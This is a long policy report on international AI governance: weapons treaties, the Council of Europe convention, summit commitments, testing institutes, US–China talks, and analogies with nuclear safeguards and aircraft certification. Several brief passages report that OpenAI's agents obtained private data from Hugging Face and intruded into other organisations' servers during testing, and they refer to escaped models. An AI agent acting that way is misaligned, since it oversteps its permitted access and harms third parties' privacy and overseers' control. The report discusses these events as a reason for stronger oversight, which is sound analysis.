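| Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Binding | Perhaps indirectly, because states must prevent weapons-making |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding once in force | No, but states would have to consider banning some uses |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Voluntary | No |
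| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary | Only if the company keeps its own promise |
| Network of testing institutes | Technical cooperation | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement among states | It has announced no such power |
| US–China incident channel | Political promise | No, it would only carry warnings |

### What the weapons conventions already forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban therefore applies equally to a pathogen designed with a chatbot. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers any toxic chemical meant for a prohibited purpose, so a newly invented nerve agent is banned even if it is not on any official list.

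Both treaties also require each state to prohibit and prevent such work by private people on its territory. The chemical convention expressly requires criminal penalties. In Resolution 1540 (2004), the UN Security Council required every UN member to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so.

What these duties require of a state whose companies build AI models is less clear. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is not itself a chemical or a weapon. One government could say it has done enough by criminalizing production of the agent, while another could argue that prevention includes restricting a model known to give such help. The second reading is reasonable, but the texts do not settle the matter, and no state is known to have invoked either convention against an AI developer.

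Enforcement is also uneven. The chemical convention has its own inspectors, but they are trained to find chemicals and would learn little in a data centre. A member can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of a site in another member state, although none is known to have done so. The biological convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Russia did this in 2022 with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its proposal. Neither convention covers hacking or loss of control, the dangers behind most of the incidents of 2026.

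### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, calls the convention the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Its purpose is to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers dangerous capabilities only as one possible threat to them.

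A state that joins the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. It must give people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected a way to complain, and adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. It must also have an oversight body with enough independence and money to do its job. Under Article 16, it must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the treaty comes to a power to stop a model, but the state can still decide against a ban.

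The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state decides how far it applies to other private companies. A state can either apply the same duties to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces the choices made so far on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and Norway will apply the duties to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will do so by implementing its AI Act, so the convention gives the AI Office no new powers over developers.

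The convention also has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. These exemptions would exclude much of the American work on classified tests of hacking ability.

The convention has a narrower exemption for research on systems that are not yet available for use, which does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents obtained private data from Hugging Face during a test, which arguably interfered with privacy. EU courts try to read EU legislation in line with treaties that the EU has joined, so once the convention is in force, it could give the Commission a modest extra argument that the AI Act covers such tests.

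The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Wahl explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. No EU country has signed separately, so among the current signatories only 15 European states, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain, can supply the three. Once these requirements are met, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified it in mid-December 2026, it could not bind anyone before 1 April 2027.

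Parties will have to report regularly to a conference of all the parties, but the convention has no court, inspectors or fines. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, is unlikely to be bound even by these terms soon. It signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration has not ratified the convention.

### The UN and the G7

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The first is an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's main task is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a capability is dangerous but not what to do about it. The panel may not study military AI.

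The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The panel presents its report there, and the two countries that chair the Dialogue summarise the discussion. Neither the report nor the summary can bind a state or company. These bodies matter mainly to the many governments that have no leading developer or expert testers of their own, because they provide a common scientific account that does not come from a company or a single powerful state.

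In its Hiroshima code of conduct from October 2023, the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, asked developers to test advanced models before and after release, share information about incidents, protect model weights and publish what their models can and cannot do. The G7 also said that companies should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but each company judges for itself whether a risk is substantial.

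Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's first analysis, published that September, drew on answers from 20 organisations. Publishing the answers in one format makes companies easier to compare. But the OECD does not audit their answers, and a company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

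### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused more on catastrophic risk than later summits and had fewer participants. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit anyone to restrict a model, but it led to a series of international scientific reports on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

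The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

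No government was responsible for checking. METR found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 companies had published a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The list includes most of the leading American developers but none of the Chinese signatories. METR counted publication and not compliance, which is much harder to see because an outsider would need access to a company's internal tests to know whether a model had crossed a threshold.

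OpenAI's pause in some internal work on Astra in August 2026 is the kind of decision the signatories had in mind. But if a company loosened its thresholds, the other signatories could only complain.

Later summits moved away from dangerous capabilities. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Leading companies at the summit also voluntarily committed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is due to host the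 next summit in 2027.

### The network of testing institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the members' joint work and omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names.

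The network's main product is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare results. The first exercise tested the general knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, along with its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts. Later exercises tested agents, including their hacking skills and whether they leaked sensitive information. The testers found that apparently minor settings, such as how many attempts an agent gets or how random its answers are, could change the results.

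This is dry work, but a law that depends on measured capability needs it. Suppose one institute gives a model a single attempt at each hacking task and another gives it ten. If the model succeeds one time in five, independently each time, the first institute will record a success rate of 20%. The second will find that the model solves about 89% of tasks at least once:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Both figures are correct, but a legal threshold of 50% would cover the model in one country and not in the other.

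The network can't settle this by itself, because its methods do not bind its members. It has no right to access models and no power over developers. A national government or the EU would have to make any decision to restrict a model.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more members joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils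 WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia were among those that signed on 31 July. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention, so states can sign both.

WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. China's announcements do not mention inspections, a duty to report incidents or a power to restrict a model. SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and internal rules. WAICO could eventually adopt stronger rules, but they would not bind American companies, and China, the only founder with leading developers, can already give orders to its own.

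WAICO's appeal to its other members is mostly political. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Most of WAICO's members have no seat in the G7 or the network of institutes. WAICO could help those countries by spreading testing skills, even without power over developers. It could also produce a second set of standards that other countries do not recognise.

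### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds that the talks produced no concrete result and describes them as preparatory. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. More than two years passed without another official AI dialogue, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

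President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to reopen government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September, and later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. In the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments used different names for the subject, with the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

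Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be valuable because China belongs to neither the G7 nor the network of institutes. But each side would have to reveal something about how it tests for hacking or weapons skills, and a good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone build that ability.

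The incident channel is more practical, but a week after Bessent's speech neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on domestic law, because the US government can only pass on what it knows, and no federal law clearly requires a developer to report an escaped model. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese company's servers in July instead of Hugging Face's, OpenAI would not have known for days that its models were responsible, and officials would have had no warning to send.

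Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement is about how armed forces use AI and would not apply to a company's model that escaped during a test.

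At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China publicly takes the opposite position. In a July 2025 speech quoted by MIRI, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". China risks little by supporting a framework while the United States refuses one, so these statements are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

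Both governments also face an internal obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in each country the people who know how to test models are often not the people with authority. A US Treasury delegation can promise to exchange testing methods, but CAISI or the NSA would have to carry out the exchange. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

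### Does soft law prepare a treaty or delay one?

Supporters of the soft approach argue that governments can't write a useful treaty until they agree on how to measure what it would restrict. The network's tests support this, since they have already revealed differences that would make a shared threshold unworkable. Voluntary promises have also turned into law. A few companies wrote the first safety frameworks on their own initiative, the Seoul summit made such frameworks a common expectation, and California's SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers a year later.

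Regular contact may also help in an emergency, because officials who have already exchanged small warnings are more likely to believe a serious one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case for the planned incident line in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*. The September summit, however, produced no formal AI agreement.

Critics reply that soft law lets governments and companies look responsible without giving anything up. Eight of the Seoul signatories were missing from METR's count and faced no known penalty. In 2023 the summits' stated concerns included catastrophe, but by 2026 their main theme was the benefits of AI. Meanwhile the models became far more capable, and the leading developers gained money and political influence they could use against a treaty.

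Environmental law offers an example for each side. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that mostly required them to do research and share information, and two years later they agreed to binding cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals. The climate convention of 1992 also began with general duties, but more than thirty years of negotiation have not produced binding limits on the emissions of all the largest polluters. Both conventions were treaties from the start, so they are imperfect guides to summit declarations. But they suggest that a weak first agreement leads to a strong one when the main producers can afford to change, as the chemical companies could once they had substitutes.

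Soft law can delay a treaty only if governments would otherwise have agreed on one. That was at least conceivable in 2023, when the United States and China signed the same warning at Bletchley, although neither was proposing binding limits. It is hard to believe in 2026, when the American president opposes global rules on principle. Abandoning the summits and the network would not have changed his mind, and it would have left a later president with fewer tests and contacts to build on. Critics of soft law are more persuasive about companies, because a legislature that accepts a voluntary framework in place of a statute gives up a power it could have used immediately, without waiting for other countries.

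## How far does the comparison with nuclear regulation hold?

People who want stronger international control of AI often point to nuclear technology, but they don't all have the same institution in mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The commission gives orders to companies, mainly to prevent accidents. The IAEA checks whether governments keep their promise not to turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it cannot shut down a reactor.

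### Licensing a reactor

In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant has to show that the plant would withstand a range of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The commission can demand changes or refuse the licence, and it can later order the plant to shut down. It also stations inspectors permanently at operating plants.

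Engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the frequency of a triggering event by the probability that each safeguard then fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail one time in 500, and its operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core from this cause is:

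1/20 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The commission's benchmark for core damage from all causes is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. An AI developer can't yet calculate a comparable probability with any confidence. Nobody has decades of failure data for a model's safeguards, and the failures may not be independent, since a jailbreak that defeats one classifier may well defeat the next.

Researchers still think much of this system could transfer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found those on domestic safety "quite optimistic". Proposals in these works include making developers show that risks stay below a set threshold, and borrowing from nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for damage and requires insurance.

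Nuclear licensing would be too slow for frontier models. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. A frontier model would be long obsolete after such a wait. Licensing a developer's laboratory and test facilities would be more practical, because they change less often than its models. Resident inspectors would be even easier to copy, because they could watch how a company runs its tests without approving each model.

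### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promises not to make nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all its nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they work. The government first declares where its nuclear facilities are and how much material each one holds, using accounts that the operators must keep. Inspectors then visit and compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to laboratories and check that the building matches its declared design.

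For stored material, inspectors use seals that show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras that record who goes near it. If the seals and recordings show that nobody has touched the material since the last visit, the old measurements still hold, so inspectors don't have to repeat them.

The IAEA plans this work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to an IAEA (2025) report on Iran. It sets such deadlines so that it can raise the alarm before a state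 finishes a weapon.

Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they rely on random samples. If they check a fraction *f* of the containers, and material is missing from *d* of them, the chance of checking at least one of those is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*d*

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium each, and the state wants to steal 8 kg. If it empties eight cans, inspectors have to check about 250 cans to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one, but they only need to weigh each can quickly. If it takes 80 g from each of 100 cans, they need to check only about 23, but with instruments precise enough to detect the loss. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95%.

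The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Baker puts its verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million, far less than a large AI data centre costs.

### Why Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

The original nuclear inspection system was good at checking declared facilities but was not designed to find secret ones. Iraq exploited this by running a weapons programme partly in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. The programme was close to success when it came to light, which happened only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker reports several explanations for the gap. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, that building a whole nuclear supply chain in secret was too difficult, and that governments would not accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

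The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, centrifuge manufacturing and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. Inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

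Even with these powers, the agency is often slow to rule out secret facilities. For 2021 it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force. The protocol is also optional. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted it, but many have not.

The record of safeguards is good but not perfect. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the treaty, none of which acquired one before leaving it. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the older system missed. Inspections were also not the only check on these programmes, since war ended Iraq's and Israel bombed the Syrian site, which the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor.

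### What happens after a breach

When the IAEA cannot verify that a state is keeping its promises, its board of 35 countries can refer the case to the UN Security Council without proving that the state is building a bomb. The agency can cut off its own technical help and suspend the state's membership privileges, but only other governments can decide to fine anyone, impose economic sanctions or use force.

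Inspectors caught North Korea breaking its commitments, but governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. The first inspections, in 1992, showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused inspectors access to two suspicious sites, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred it to the UN Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for several years, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

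Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in the early 2000s, and a 2015 agreement placed its programme under unusually close monitoring. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% dates from that month and stands at 440.9 kg, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If all of it was at 60%, the stock contained more than ten significant quantities:

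440.9 × 0.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Iran later let inspectors back into many of its undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. Another war began on 28 February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for and that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. According to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026), inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes.

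Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* supports a similar agency for AI but concedes that bombs fell on Iran even though almost nobody doubted the IAEA's main findings. An AI agency could likewise establish what a developer had done, but governments would still have to agree on a response.

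### The bargain and the time it took

Governments accepted inspections partly because they got something in return. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Supplier countries reinforce this arrangement with their own export controls. The nuclear powers also volunteered their commercial plants for inspection, which eased fears that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

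A similar bargain for AI could offer advanced chips, or access to the best models, to countries that accept inspection. But any country can already download capable open models for free, and countries that find those models good enough would have little reason to accept inspection in exchange for something slightly better.

The nuclear bargain is also a poor fit because its inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would subject countries with no frontier developer to close inspection and largely exempt the United States and China. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent. From the late 1980s, each side inspected the other's declared sites, with quotas of 10 to 28 visits a year depending on the treaty, and used satellites to look for undeclared ones.

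All of this took decades. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance, according to work that Hatz reviews. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Inspections of all declared nuclear material in a country began in the 1970s, about 25 years after the Baruch Plan, and the Additional Protocol followed about 25 years later.

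*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites this history as encouraging because it shows that a weak inspectorate can become a strong one. But the physics of a bomb changed little while diplomats negotiated, whereas an AI treaty that took even five years to negotiate could be out of date before it came into force.

### Chips, weights and fissile material

The IAEA tracks fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, because it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Training a frontier model similarly depends on advanced chips, but the trained model is a file that can be copied.

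| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A handful of firms | Any developer with enough computing power and skill |
| Can instruments detect it? | Yes, it gives off radiation and leaves traces | Not individually, though large data centres are easy to see | No |
| What does a theft leave behind? | A smaller stock | A smaller stock | The original, intact |
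| Is there an agreed dangerous amount? | Yes, the significant quantity | No | No |

Chips are the closest AI equivalent of fissile material, and they are easier to control in one respect, because their supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's, as Baker notes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using printing machines that only ASML supplies. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to reports that Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China on a large scale, and argues that Chinese firms may in time learn to make equivalents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that chips are easier to smuggle because they are not radioactive, so border guards have no equivalent of a radiation detector to find them.

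The comparison is much weaker for model weights. Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy may be running within hours, so monthly inspections would be useless. Safeguards for weights would have to prevent the theft itself, which is a task for computer security.

Choosing a dangerous amount of computing power is also difficult. A policy brief from PRCP (2024) warns that a "significant quantity" of computing power would always be a moving target because algorithms keep improving. Suppose that a certain hacking ability takes 10^26 operations of training compute today, and that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would be:

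10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

That is below even the EU's threshold. The nuclear figures are disputed too. A critique published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Inspectors can still work with a rough number, as long as governments agree on it and it stays useful for years. An AI agency would need to revise its number regularly, and each revision could reopen the negotiation.

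Measuring capability directly would avoid this problem but create another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector can count centrifuges without being as skilled as the people who built them, but judging a model's abilities may require skills equal to the model's own.

Critics also object that private companies lead AI development, while governments ran the early nuclear programmes. This difference matters less than it seems, because safeguards already cover many privately owned nuclear plants. Governments make the operators keep the required accounts of nuclear material, and they could place similar duties on AI developers.

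### Could inspectors verify an agreement on AI?

Baker's study, which he wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, makes the most detailed case that AI agreements could be verified. He considers one kind of agreement, rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips, and one way to check compliance, using mechanisms built into the chips. For example, a chip might keep a log of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Baker then asks whether the likely objections would be worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

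The main objection is secrecy, since companies would fear that inspectors could steal their models. But Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors count missile warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He concludes that the remaining problems would be manageable if engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and if governments set up a limited inspection system early, so that they can expand it when the political will exists.

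*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions. It rates compulsory hardware inventories, the closest match to nuclear accounting, as having low feasibility for now because no central body has the power to demand them. It rates a shared database of public information about AI projects as highly feasible, but governments would learn little from it about what developers hide.

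The AI Frontiers article rejects the nuclear model more fundamentally. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position. Controls on AI would therefore affect far more harmless activity, and there would be no obvious point at which to set a limit. The article favours standards bodies and regulators for particular industries instead. Its argument is persuasive against a general ban on spreading AI, but less so against rules for training runs that need thousands of specialised chips, which are all that Baker proposes to verify.

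This narrow scope is also the main weakness of Baker's proposal as a response to the events of 2026. Chip inspections could reveal a secret training run, but the intrusions into Hugging Face and other organisations happened while developers were using permitted computers to test models they had already trained. An inspector who checked only chips and training records would have found nothing wrong. Detecting that kind of failure requires inspecting how a company runs its tests, which is closer to the job of a resident inspector at a power plant than to the IAEA's.

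## What do aviation and drug regulation show about approval before use?

In most countries, a regulator must accept evidence that a new airliner or medicine is safe before anyone may sell it. Some people who build AI have asked for a similar rule. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reproduces Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he said he would create an agency to license the most capable models. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called in October 2026 for an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

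The aviation and drug industries prove safety in different ways. Engineers understand why an aircraft flies, so they can calculate how a design will behave and then test the calculation. Drug companies often can't predict what a new compound will do in the body, so they try it on small groups of people before larger ones. AI models are more like drugs in this respect, because developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it.

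### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design through type certification, which *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes. The manufacturer consults the FAA about its design and then applies. They draw up a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and agree on a test or calculation to show that the design meets each one. The manufacturer then tests prototypes under load on the ground and flies them in a wide range of conditions. If the FAA accepts the results, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory needs a separate production certificate to build copies, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains. The whole process usually takes five to nine years for a new type.

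The usual limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach that total, so engineers rely on calculation and backup systems. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and a second, independent sensor does the same. Both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours:

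1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

With only one sensor, the rate is 10,000 times worse than the limit.

*Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for AI, and argues that the public, not engineers, should decide what it is.

Salvador calls the FAA's process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but the airliner's design did not cause the crash.

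### How countries check each other's regulators

An airliner may land in dozens of countries, and certifying it again in each one would be wasteful. Under Article 33 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, signed in Chicago in 1944, members recognise each other's certificates if they were issued under standards that meet an international minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets that minimum.

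ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors ask a standard set of questions about eight areas, including aviation law, airworthiness and accident investigation. Each state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO had audited 187 states by January 2025, and dozens scored below 75%, according to ICAO (2025). If a state lets an operator fly below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to every member.

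ICAO can't ground an aircraft, so enforcement depends on the countries where airlines want to land. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates other countries' regulators against ICAO standards. When the FAA moved Mexico to its lower category in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own names (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*). Mexico regained the higher rating in 2023.

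The EU goes further and bans airlines outright. In June 2026 its list contained 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities the European Commission considered inadequate, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). The same update to the list ended a 20-year ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines. The ban had eventually made the country's government stricter with its own airlines. Its regulator had recently suspended five carriers' certificates as part of its effort to get the ban lifted, leaving only seven active, ch-aviation (2026) reported.

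Some proposals for international AI institutions would certify jurisdictions in the same way. A country could refuse hosted models from any state that failed an audit, and that state's developers would lose customers in the refusing country. The method works less well for published weights, because people can download them without the government's permission. It also works best when the country setting the conditions has the larger market, so few governments could put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

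### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS pushed the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On both flights those readings were false, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

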